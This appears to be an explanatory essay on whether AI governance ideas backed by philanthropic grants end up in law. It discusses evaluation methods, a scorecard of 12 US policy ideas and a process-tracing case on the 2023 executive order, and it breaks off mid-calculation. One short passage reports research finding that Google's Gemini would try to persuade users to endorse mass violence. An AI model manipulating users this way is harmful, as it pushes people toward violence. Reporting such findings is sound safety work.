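# Policy uptake of AI governance ideas as a measure of funded advocacy success

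## What policy uptake is and why funders use it as evidence

Policy uptake is the appearance of an idea in an official text or institution, such as a bill, executive order, law, regulation or agency. Philanthropic funders of work on AI governance (the laws, norms and institutions that shape how companies and states build and use AI) often cite it as evidence of what their money has achieved. For example, a foundation might pay a think tank that proposes a rule, then count the grant as a success when a government adopts it. A funded idea is a policy proposal that a grantee (an organisation or person who receives the money) develops or promotes.

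A small recent example comes from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth. Its *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) includes a $63,000 grant to the EvalEval Coalition, a 400-member research group that built a common format for recording AI test results. Researchers and companies publish these results in many places and often leave out the test conditions, so the same model can get different scores on the same benchmark. Founders Pledge says that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, has adopted the format.

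CAISI, a public body, now uses a format made by EvalEval, a grantee. But the $63,000 grant pays for a public dashboard on which policymakers and researchers can read and compare results, not for the format, so what the grant buys is not what persuaded CAISI. Founders Pledge doesn't claim otherwise, and seems to mention the adoption as a credential of the group. We can't tell from the adoption whether CAISI would have written a similar format itself if EvalEval had not existed, whether the format changes how CAISI tests models or what AI companies do after the tests, or whether CAISI will still use it in three years.

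### From a grant to a change in risk

A grant achieves its final purpose, if at all, through a chain of events. The grantee spends the money on research or lobbying, and an idea starts to circulate among officials and their advisers. Someone writes it into an official text, the text takes effect as law, AI developers change their conduct, and the risk to the public falls or rises. Measuring uptake means observing the middle of this chain, the official text and sometimes the law. The steps before and after are harder to observe, because officials come to ideas largely through private conversations and developers respond to rules largely inside their companies.

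*Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, published in late 2020 by the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), opens with a case from outside AI in which nearly every step from grant to law is visible. It dates from the break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on nuclear proliferation, and Ash Carter and others wrote a report for it on control of the Soviet arsenal. Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later spoke of the report's "astounding effect", and Carter stayed after the meeting to draft a bill with the senators' staff. The resulting Nunn–Lugar Act helped former Soviet states dismantle more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles by 2013.

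This is about as good as the evidence gets, but it is still incomplete. In a footnote, Open Philanthropy quotes a later book by Carter and William Perry, who recalled that the two senators and their staff "were working on a similar scheme for joint action". Some version of the act might have passed without the foundations' money, though nobody can say how much later or weaker it would have been. Fewer warheads presumably means fewer for terrorists to steal, but the effect on nuclear theft also has to be inferred because no one can count thefts that did not happen.

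AI cases usually offer less evidence. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, CAISI has published evaluations of several Chinese models, but the public record does not yet show how federal agencies use the findings in procurement or in protecting critical infrastructure. The connection between funding and proposals can also be unclear. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, works on AI, immigration and science policy. It names Open Philanthropy and three other foundations among its funders and describes the vast majority of its support as unrestricted, meaning that it can choose how to spend the money. That may well be the best way to fund a think tank, but it makes it nearly impossible to match one foundation's grant to one proposal.

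Some grantees influence AI companies directly. FAR.AI, a research group that Founders Pledge supports, found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. Founders Pledge reports that Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. A funder who counted only official texts would miss this change because no legislature took part.

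### Why funders look at official texts

Global health funders can often rely on randomised trials, in which researchers give a treatment to randomly chosen villages or patients and compare them with others who don't receive it. Advocacy aimed at the US Congress or the European Union can't be tested this way, because there is only one of each and therefore no control group.

The outcome that matters most to AI funders is hard to observe. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, point out that funders in this field want to prevent catastrophes, which are rare, and that human extinction could happen only once. There are few past cases to learn from, and if no catastrophe comes, nobody can easily tell whether a given grant helped to avert it. Environmental funders can at least measure water quality or carbon emissions. AI funders rely on what Campos and Schiff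 call "indirect indicators", and their choice of indicator depends on their prior views about what makes a catastrophe more likely.

An official text has advantages over other indirect indicators. It is public and dated, so anyone can compare its wording with a proposal that a grantee published two years earlier. It is also closer to the goal than a count of reports, and IFP tries "not to count the stack of papers published" as its measure of success. Much of the other evidence is private. In a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient staff say they learn from seeing what their grants did or did not achieve and from "special funder access to private information". Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, which supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, some of them for advocacy, offers its disbursement report to people considering giving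 more than $100,000. Outsiders checking a funder's record must therefore rely mostly on laws, though evaluators dispute whether advocacy can be measured at all.

### Counterfactual, durability and sign

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the grant or the advocacy. Campos and Schiff explain it with a researcher, Alice, who receives a grant. The grant's impact is the difference between what happens with her work and what would have happened without it. If ten other teams are pursuing the same question, that difference may be tiny. The same reasoning applies to harm. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, and critics say the money sped up a dangerous technology. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the sum elsewhere. Both sides agree that OpenAI received the grant and later succeeded. They disagree only about what would have happened without the money, which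 nobody can observe.

Durability is how long a policy stays in force and keeps its content. Protecting a policy after its adoption can require continued funding. Founders Pledge, for example, gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and press work in defence of the UK's AI safety institutions, because political support for them has weakened and "what took years to build could be dismantled quickly".

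The sign of a policy is whether its total effect is good or bad. Open Philanthropy asked in 2020 whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by favouring AI development in countries with lower safety standards. It called this kind of doubt sign uncertainty, and showed with a little arithmetic why it matters. Take a grant of $1 million with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing:

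0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit.

Now suppose that a third of the "nothing" is really harm, so that the grant has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of damage:

0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 0 = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit.

The second grant is still twice as likely to help as to hurt, but each unit of benefit costs twice as much. Uptake is the same in the good and bad outcomes because the law passes in both.

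### Compute thresholds and general-purpose AI models

Several of the best-known disputes over uptake in AI concern a compute threshold, the number of arithmetic operations in training above which a legal rule applies to an AI model. These operations are counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, as it processes a large body of text. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word, in that text. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 FLOP, which is the threshold in the US executive order of 2023. One chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take over 3,000 years to do that many, and 10,000 such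 chips running at full speed would take just under four months.

Lawmakers who set a compute threshold use compute as a stand-in for what a model can do. Models trained in similar ways tend to become more capable as training compute grows. Developers also know roughly how much compute they will use before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. In comments on a draft California report about advanced models, LawAI, a legal research group, argued that a threshold should be a "clear, measurable, and verifiable bar" and that compute, though imperfect, fits best at present. It also warned that any threshold will become obsolete. Better training methods produce the same ability with less compute, so models trained with a given amount of compute gradually become more capable.

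The EU's AI Act, the bloc's main law on the technology, has a different central term, "general-purpose AI model", which means a model that can perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products. The term covers the language model behind a chatbot but not a system that only reads mammograms.

### How much money is involved

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its president, Emily Oehlsen, reports AI commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. These figures cover "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", and Oehlsen does not say whether they include policy grants. Technical safety research took $157 million in 2025, so policy, if included, shared the remaining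 $194 million or so with everything else in the total. Biosecurity commitments are counted separately and have passed $150 million so far in 2026. Some of the commitments run for two or three years, so the annual figures don't equal a year's spending.

The larger funding figures in circulation cover more than AI. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient will give about $2 billion across all its causes in 2026 and has given $7 billion since it began. The $40 billion in the title is a projection of yearly giving to all kinds of charity from new wealth at AI companies. For comparison, Coefficient has committed $1 billion for 2026 to global health programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell, according to Reid (2026) in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*.

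Other funders of AI governance are much smaller, at least in what they publish. Founders Pledge made five grants in the first half of 2026, totaling a little over $1 million. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes a separate effort, which funds policy research and civic projects focused more on the public interest in AI than on catastrophe. Election spending is separate from grantmaking. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million. Pro-safety committees now spend heavily too.

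Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer and critic of the funders whose work Fortune (2025) describes, counts more than $1 billion given over the years by a handful of donors for work on existential risk from AI. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, cited her research when he argued that public distrust of AI is manufactured. His argument has the same gap as a funder's claim that its grants got a law passed, because the amount spent doesn't show that the spending caused the change.

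### What funders now say about policy

Coefficient Giving claims credit for laws more readily in housing than in AI. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger lists the organisation's biggest wins, including two housing reforms, New York's City of Yes and California's SB 79, on which grantees "led the charge". The entry on AI mentions no law. It says that Coefficient "jumpstarted the field" from 2015 onwards, and the letter's main example is MATS, a training programme that began with five fellows and now takes about 100 at a time. Berger also writes that Coefficient has no single theory of how to make AI go well. This fits what the foundation said in 2020, when it had no settled list of policy goals, though a funder under political attack might have other reasons not to publicise laws it helped pass.

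In July, Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) made a bolder claim. It credits IFP, which Watney co-founded, with an "incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact" across its areas of work, including AI. "Counterfactual" means that the policies would not have happened, or not in the same form, without IFP. The announcement gives no example, and it is weak evidence because it was written to welcome a new colleague and Coefficient Giving was an early funder of IFP. IFP's own newsletters are more modest. In January, IFP (2026) reported that the White House Council of Economic Advisers had cited its research in a report on AI, which shows that someone there had read the research, or at least found it useful to quote.

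On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order for the government to test the most advanced models for hacking ability before their release. Founders Pledge concludes that sufficiently capable models "force a government response whatever the politics". If so, governments would have acted even without the grants, and funders can at most claim credit for influencing when governments acted and what their policies said.

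## Choosing what to count before the outcome is known

A funder that wants to know how often its ideas become law has to write them down before it knows which ones succeed. Suppose a foundation's grantees promote 12 proposals, and each has a 10% chance of adoption whatever the grantees do. If the chances are independent, the probability that governments adopt at least one is

1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 0.72.

This foundation has an almost three in four chance of having a law to show its donors, even though its money changed nothing. If it backed 100 such proposals, it could expect about ten to become law. Someone who saw only those ten couldn't distinguish it from a foundation whose grantees overcame strong opposition to get ten laws passed. Seeing the other 90 as well would let them work out the success rate and ask whether similar proposals do any worse without a funder.

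Besides a title, each policy idea on the list needs a jurisdiction, a deadline, a person to score it and the minimum result that will count as success. The title "Better testing of AI models" could describe many different government actions, but two people who disagree about AI policy would probably score this statement the same way: "By the end of 2026, a US law in force requires developers to hire an outside auditor to test their largest models before release."

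### Grades of uptake

Setting a least result requires a scale. A simple one has five grades:

- A citation: an official document mentions the idea or recommends it.
- A bill: a legislator introduces or circulates a draft law that contains it.
- An enacted provision: the idea has become law, but nobody has to comply yet.
- A binding rule: the people it covers must obey it now.
- An enforced rule: an authority checks whether they obey, and acts when they don't.

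These grades are easy to confuse, as the case of independent audits of AI developers shows. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed the first state law that requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start of the audit duty. In December 2026 the audit rule is therefore enacted but does not yet bind any developer.

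Early versions of Virginia's SB 384 would have set up a licensing system for AI auditors. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the version that passed only directs a state commission to study the idea. An advocate could truthfully say that Virginia enacted the auditing bill, even though the law cites the licensing idea without adopting it.

The grades rank outcomes but don't measure the distance between them, so adding them up as points would be a mistake. Some texts are also hard to grade. The president's June 2026 order on testing advanced models, for example, is in force, but developers take part voluntarily, so it is closer to a citation than to a binding rule.

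### Whether the idea changed a decision

A grade shows how far an idea got, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. Carol Weiss, a Harvard sociologist who studied how governments use social research, drew the distinctions that evaluators still use, and the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) sets them out. Officials make instrumental use of research when they apply it directly to a decision, conceptual use when it changes how they think about a problem, and tactical use when they cite it to support or attack a proposal. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Using Research* describes a similar "political" use by decision makers who have already settled on a position.

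Suppose a think tank publishes a report proposing a compute threshold. One official has no number in mind and copies the report's figure, which is instrumental use. Another reads several such reports, comes to see training compute as something a government can measure, and years later writes a rule with a different number, which is conceptual use. A third, whose minister has already chosen the threshold, cites the report in a footnote. An evaluator searching official texts will find the footnote first, although it is the weakest evidence of influence, and may never find the conceptual use.

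Weiss thought direct use of research was rare. Her 1979 article, summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, lists the conditions for it: a well-defined decision, officials with the authority to make it, an issue that depends on information, and clear findings that arrive in time and don't conflict with strong political interests. In *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address, she told evaluators that a single study's results seldom change the programme it examined. Ideas from many studies spread instead through staff, expert commissions, the press and interest groups. She added that legislators often trust evidence more when it comes from an interest group, because they know what the group wants. That may be encouraging for funders of advocacy, but Weiss also warned that many of the ideas that spread through these channels are "partial, oversimplified, inadequate,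 or wrong".

These categories are hard to apply to a real law. The National Research Council notes that researchers have no access to officials' thoughts, and that officials probably can't separate the kinds of use either. Tactical use can matter too, because opponents find it harder to ignore an argument backed by evidence. If two undecided legislators vote for a law because of research cited in a footnote, that research helped pass the law without influencing its sponsor.

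### A scorecard of 12 ideas from 2023

In April 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy and sat on the board of the AI company Anthropic, published 12 ideas for US policy. He offered them as tentative personal opinions and said none was original to him. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the list with objections in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety*.

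The list suits a trial scorecard because it has a date and fixed wording, and nobody chose its items because they had already succeeded. Muehlhauser left out export controls on chips, noting that the United States already had them. But Open Philanthropy never adopted the list as its goals, so the score doesn't show whether the foundation succeeded.

Much of what has happened since comes from three state laws: California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three cover "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that large developers will have to file a statement of identity and ownership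 with the state's financial regulator before they develop or deploy a frontier model in the state.

The fullest text in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that went to committee on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It provides for a public register of developers, annual audits and emergency orders to suspend a dangerous model (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A 2025 Senate bill goes further and would require approval from the Energy Department before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Senate negotiators have since drafted a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A House draft would extend a 2015 law that lets companies share information on cyber threats without breaking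 antitrust rules (Roll Call, 2026).

| Muehlhauser's idea | Status in US law, December 2026 | Highest grade reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Control exports of frontier models | A January 2025 rule required licences to export the weights (trained parameters) of the largest closed models. The Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. | Enacted, then dropped |
| 2. Require security features on advanced chips | The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location. | Bill |
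| 3. Track advanced chips and license large clusters | The 2023 executive order made owners report large clusters but not seek a licence. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. | Binding in part, then revoked |
| 4. Track and license frontier model development | New York and Illinois will require filings from 2027. Licensing exists only in bills. | Enacted in part |
| 5. Require strong information security | California makes large developers publish and follow a plan that covers the security of model weights. Each developer sets its own standard. | Binding in part |
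| 6. Require testing, some of it by independent auditors | Illinois audits start in 2028 and, as Levi and colleagues note, check compliance with the law. | Enacted in part |
| 7. Fund particular kinds of AI safety research | The National Science Foundation opened a $20 million programme in February 2023, before the list appeared. | Already under way |
| 8. Fund research on defensive information security | Federal agencies have paid for such research for decades. | Already under way |
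| 9. Protect safety collaboration from antitrust law | The 2015 law that Roll Call describes covers cyber threats, not AI safety work in general. | Already law in part |
| 10. Require reports of certain AI incidents | California requires them within 15 days. New York and Illinois have passed 72-hour limits, according to Future of Privacy Forum. | Binding |
| 11. Clarify developers' liability for harm | California stops developers from pleading that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The duty of care is still a draft. | Binding in part |
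| 12. Create means of rapid shutdown | The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model, but would not require a physical off switch. | Bill |

The table's highest grade is "binding" because checking whether any authority has enforced these rules needs separate evidence. Some grades are debatable. For example, a generous scorer might count licences for chip exports towards idea 3.

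The success rate depends almost entirely on the counting rule, so a press officer could truthfully report that all 12 ideas succeeded and a critic that none did. All 12 appear, at least in part, in a bill or something stronger. Ten appear in a law, order, regulation or funded programme of any date, and seven in one that governments adopted after April 2023. Five of those seven are still on the books. Three bind anyone today, and only incident reporting does so in full. None appears in a federal rule that now binds AI developers.

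Much of the apparent success comes from vague wording. Incident reporting counts as a full success because Muehlhauser asked only for "certain kinds" of it. He wrote that even the broadest funding strategy for information security would help, so idea 8 was already met when he published it. Idea 4 combines two requests, one much harder to meet than the other, and a scorer who accepts either can record New York's filing requirement as a win for licensing. The vagueness also kept Cowen from deciding whether to oppose ideas 3 to 6, because he did not know "how strict a standard is intended". He opposed liability and called idea 2 a proposal for a surveillance society, so he would see some of the misses in the table as good news.

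Soon after the list appeared, a reader opened a prediction market for each idea on whether the United States would adopt it by 2028. A useful side effect of such markets is that someone must define "adopt" before the outcome is known.

The successes also overlap. Four of the five ideas still on the books rest on the same three state laws, which are very similar, so they are closer to one success than four. The FRONTIER Act would override much of all three laws at once. But the table also leaves out successes in blocking a policy. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. For advocates who had fought the ban, this probably mattered more than several of the entries above, but it put none of their ideas into an official text.

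### The missing denominator

Funders and advocates tend to announce the laws that passed and rarely publish the full list of what they tried. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt wrote in Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011 that even well-designed and well-funded campaigns usually fail to reach their more modest goals. They added that many groups will claim to be the decisive force behind any law that passes. If five groups each claim the same law and none mentions its failures, a donor reading their reports sees five successes in five attempts.

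Few advocacy groups have collected the evidence that would correct this. *Effective Advocacy Evaluation* (Morariu and Brennan, 2009) reports a survey of 211 organisations, in which only 25% had evaluated their advocacy and 17% had ever worked with an outside evaluator. The survey is old and none of it concerns AI, but the incentive to avoid evaluation hasn't gone away. One consultant told Morariu and Brennan that grantees panic when a funder mentions evaluation, because they think it means showing a policy win.

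### The dispute over metrics

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied Congress for AI safety laws until it ran out of money in 2025. After Open Philanthropy, Longview and three other funders turned CAIP down, he published a long criticism that quoted their replies. Open Philanthropy wrote that CAIP's counterfactual impact did not clear its "especially high bar" for lobbying groups, and that it had doubts about CAIP's political aptitude. Green-Lowe asks where the bar was and, for instance, how many bills CAIP should have edited for $2 million.

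He previously helped counties score applications for homelessness grants. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance, and applicants knew the scale in advance. For AI advocacy, he suggests counting edits to bills, weighted by importance, along with endorsements in congressional offices' press releases, favourable mentions in the press and meetings with politicians. A funder could still overrule the total if it recorded its reasons.

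Green-Lowe is a disappointed applicant, and CAIP might have scored badly on a written scale too, but his complaint doesn't depend on CAIP deserving the money. If a funder never writes down how it weighs its criteria, neither the funder nor anyone else can check later whether it applied them.

Green-Lowe's own account is the main source for the funders' answers. Open Philanthropy publishes criteria, including track record, strategic judgement and cost-effectiveness, but weighs them "holistically". A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations for work on catastrophic risks, told Green-Lowe that no functional fund in the world has formal criteria. Green-Lowe replies with examples of foundations that do. The fund's managers score applications from −5 to +5 and approve those whose average passes a threshold, once 2.9, but each manager decides what earns a 3. A colleague had liked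 the idea of rating grants in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, but he later concluded that such estimates are very hard to get right and grantmakers mostly have to make qualitative guesses.

Teles and Schmitt had made a stronger case against counting 14 years earlier. They compare two well-funded American campaigns that used similar strategies. Health care reform passed in 2010, while the plan to cap carbon emissions and trade permits never reached the Senate floor. They suggest the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck". If so, a funder can learn little from the outcome about which campaign was better run. Tactics also stop working once everyone uses them, as happened with flooding Congress with phone calls.

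Teles and Schmitt are just as wary of interim goals, which include most of Green-Lowe's measures. A win in one state may be a fluke. A modest law can persuade politicians that they have dealt with the problem, and an early victory can rouse the opposition. Advocates who must hit milestones may also keep to a plan after events have made it useless. Teles and Schmitt therefore call evaluation a craft of trained judgement and compare the evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who must draw conclusions from biased and incomplete sources. They would have funders judge whether an organisation can adapt, and whether a whole portfolio of grants succeeds over many years, with a few large successes making up for many failures.

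In a later interview with Firetail, *A shield not a sword*, they say they wrote the article to help people resist bad demands from donors. Teles complains of "vanity metrics" such as downloads and retweets. He compares advocacy to spinning a revolver with 20,000 chambers. The advocate must have a bullet ready, but chance mostly decides when it fires. A group that passed a bill may have had a terrible strategy and been lucky. Teles says he is not "a complete measurement nihilist", though. He favours measurement that helps an organisation improve, but worries that it turns into auditing once a donor starts to look.

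This worry applies with some force to Green-Lowe's list. Most bills die in committee, so a lobbyist paid for each edit would do best by improving bills that have no opponents because they have no chance of passing. A lobbyist paid for each enacted provision would ask for whatever a legislature was about to do anyway, or settle for a law that only creates a study commission. Green-Lowe answers that funders can also score quality, and that nobody accuses food inspectors of corrupting restaurants by publishing a checklist. But a clean kitchen is most of what the inspector wants, whereas an edited bill is several uncertain steps away from a lower risk of catastrophe, which leaves more room to meet the measure without advancing the goal.

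Trained judgement is only as good as the person who exercises it. Teles and Schmitt want evaluators who have a deep feel for politics and have earned insiders' trust over years. Green-Lowe looked up the staff of five AI safety funders and found few with much experience of political advocacy and none who had made grants at a traditional foundation. If he is right, these funders can't rely much on Teles and Schmitt's approach. His count relied on online profiles and biographies, so he may have missed people.

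Much of the disagreement is about what grantees should have to promise. A funder can record its own forecasts, with a probability and a minimum grade for each idea, and leave grantees free to change course. Teles and Schmitt's objections mostly don't apply to such a record, and their own proposal requires one, because nobody can judge a portfolio without knowing every bet in it. Longview says it already attaches numerical predictions to the grants it recommends. If it published them alongside the results, including failures, outsiders could calculate its success rate.

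## Tracing an idea from a grant to a legal text: the 2023 US executive order

A scorecard shows which ideas became law, but not whether a grant contributed. Checking that means following one idea from the funder's payment to the legal text and looking for evidence at each step. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, is a good case for this. It required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Four months earlier, the president of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that had recently received a gift from Open Philanthropy, had asked Congress for reports on training runs above the same figure.

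Process tracing tests a causal claim about a single case. The investigator works out what evidence each step should have left behind if the claim is true, looks for it, and asks how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. Political scientists developed the method, and evaluators of advocacy, who can rarely use randomised trials, have begun to borrow it (Welle and Punton, *Process Tracing in Impact Evaluation*, 2015). *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns* (Punton and Welle, 2015) examines two early uses, one on Oxfam's contribution to universal health care in Ghana and the other on how an index of governments' commitment to fighting hunger affected policy in Tanzania.

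Crediting a funder with the executive order's threshold requires evidence for two claims. The first is that Open Philanthropy's money led RAND to make its proposal, and the second is that RAND's proposal led the White House to choose its figure.

### The sequence of events

- **2019 to 2021.** Open Philanthropy gives $97 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Its founding director is Jason Matheny, who previously ran a research agency for the US intelligence services.
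- **March 2021 to June 2022.** Matheny works in the White House on technology and national security. In July 2022, the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) notes, he becomes president of RAND.
- **April 2023.** Open Philanthropy makes a gift to RAND. Its gifts for the year came to $16 million by Senator Ted Cruz's count, which would put this one at about $5.5 million.
- **22 June 2023.** Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, asks a House committee to require reports on large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. His examples are more than 1,000 AI chips, 10^26 operations and 100 billion parameters.
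- **19 September 2023.** Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, gives a Senate subcommittee six recommendations. He suggests 10^26 operations as the point at which developers must protect a model from theft.
- **October 2023.** Open Philanthropy gives RAND another $10.5 million.
- **30 October 2023.** Biden signs the order.

The October gift can't have paid for testimony in June or September, although RAND might have known that it was coming. The April gift came about two months before the June testimony. Neither was a payment for lobbying on a threshold. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* describes the October money as a gift for Matheny to spend at his discretion. According to Open Philanthropy, he chose to spend it on a training programme in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China, and a fund for research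 that policymakers could use. Luke Muehlhauser recommended the gift, and his 12 ideas from April 2023 included tracking both large clusters and the development of frontier models.

### Did the order adopt all six recommendations?

In September 2024, Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in Alstott's testimony. Anyone can check this by comparing the testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), with section 4 of the order, which covers safety and security. The official version of the order is in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

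| Alstott's recommendation | What section 4 did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Owners of very large clusters must report them, secure them and check who runs very large computations on them. | Owners had to report each cluster's location and computing power, but had no duty to secure it. Commerce had to propose rules for checking foreign customers only. | Partial |
| 2. Developers of models above 10^26 operations must keep them from being stolen or leaked. | Developers had to report what protections they used. The order set no minimum. | Reporting only |
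| 3. Independent assessors must review these models before and during training and before release, and unsafe models could be held back. | Developers had to report the results of their own safety tests. The order created no independent review and no power to delay a release. | Reporting only |
| 4. Companies and agencies get a safe harbour, meaning legal protection, for sharing safety problems. | Homeland Security had to set up an advisory board that could discuss AI incidents. The order gave no legal protection. | None |
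| 5. Sellers of made-to-order DNA, and of machines that make it, must check their customers. | The White House had to write a framework encouraging such checks. Federally funded researchers would have to buy from sellers that followed it. | Partial |
| 6. Sellers must screen DNA above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences. | The same framework covered this, with a process for identifying dangerous sequences but no minimum length. | Partial |

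The order took up five of Alstott's six subjects but none of his recommendations in full. Cruz is roughly right only if "captures" means "deals with the same topic", not that the government did what Alstott asked. The largest gap is in the third row, where Alstott compared his proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. An FAA reviewer can stop a launch, whereas under the order an official only receives a company's test results.

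This gap is weak evidence about RAND's influence, though, because an official who fully agreed with Alstott's testimony might still have written this order. A president can't create a licensing system by executive order alone, since an order has to rely on powers that Congress has already granted. For the reports, Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950.

Cruz could have made a better case with Matheny's June testimony. Matheny asked mainly for reports, which is what the order required. Both he and the order applied the 10^26 threshold to a requirement to report training runs, whereas Alstott applied it to a security requirement.

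But the other numbers don't match either man's. The order's cluster rule applied to machines in one data centre, joined by fast networking, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. That would take 100,000 chips performing 10^15 operations a second each, ten times Alstott's example and a hundred times Matheny's. Chips do simpler arithmetic faster, and using those higher speeds might reduce the count to tens of thousands, still well above both examples. Matheny's threshold of 100 billion parameters became "at least tens of billions" in the order's definition of the models it covered. The order also set a separate limit of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than the general limit, and neither man had mentioned anything like it.

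The order's thresholds for computing clusters and models fit together. A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. Whoever chose the cluster figure probably considered which machines could train a reportable model quickly, rather than copying a number from testimony.

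### Four kinds of evidence

Process tracers sort evidence into four tests, according to what passing or failing would show.

**A straw in the wind** is evidence that makes a claim slightly more or less likely without settling it. While the White House drafted the order, Open Philanthropy was paying for fellows in several federal agencies. That is a little more likely if its network shaped the text, but the fellows could easily have been there and had no effect.

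A **hoop test** is one that a true claim has to pass. If RAND's proposal caused the 10^26 figure, RAND must have made the proposal before officials settled on the figure. Matheny mentioned 10^26 in June 2023, so the claim passes. If he had first mentioned it in November, the claim would have failed, at least as far as his testimony is concerned. Passing doesn't prove much, because many false claims pass too. The same claim about any other group that published the figure by early October would also pass.

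Smoking-gun evidence strongly confirms a claim if found, but its absence only slightly weakens the claim. An example would be an email in which a White House official told Alstott "we are using your number." Officials often settle such things by phone or in person, so the claim could be true even if no such email exists.

A **doubly decisive test** confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. It would take something like a complete drafting file, with every version dated and the source of each figure recorded. If 10^26 first appeared in text from RAND, and officials had considered no other source, the file would show that the figure came from RAND. An earlier appearance in an official's own notes from May would show that it did not. Evaluators of advocacy almost never get a file like this.

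It isn't always obvious which test a piece of evidence belongs to. The match between RAND's 10^26 and the order's could be close to a smoking gun or barely better than a straw in the wind, depending on how likely the White House was to choose that number anyway.

### How much the matching number should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this dependence precise. Let C be the claim that RAND's proposal caused the figure, and M the observation that the two figures match. Then

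P(C given M) = P(C) × P(M if C) / [P(C) × P(M if C) + P(not C) × P(M if not C)].

Say that before comparing the texts an evaluator gives C a probability of 0.3. If C is true, a match is very likely but not certain, since officials might accept a proposal and then adjust the number in review, so call it 0.9. Suppose also that without RAND's influence there was still a 0.4 chance of the White House choosing 10^26. These numbers are only illustrations. They give

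0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.27 / 0.55 ≈ 0.49.

The match has raised the probability from 0.3 to about a half. Now suppose that the White House would have had only a 0.05 chance of choosing the figure without RAND:

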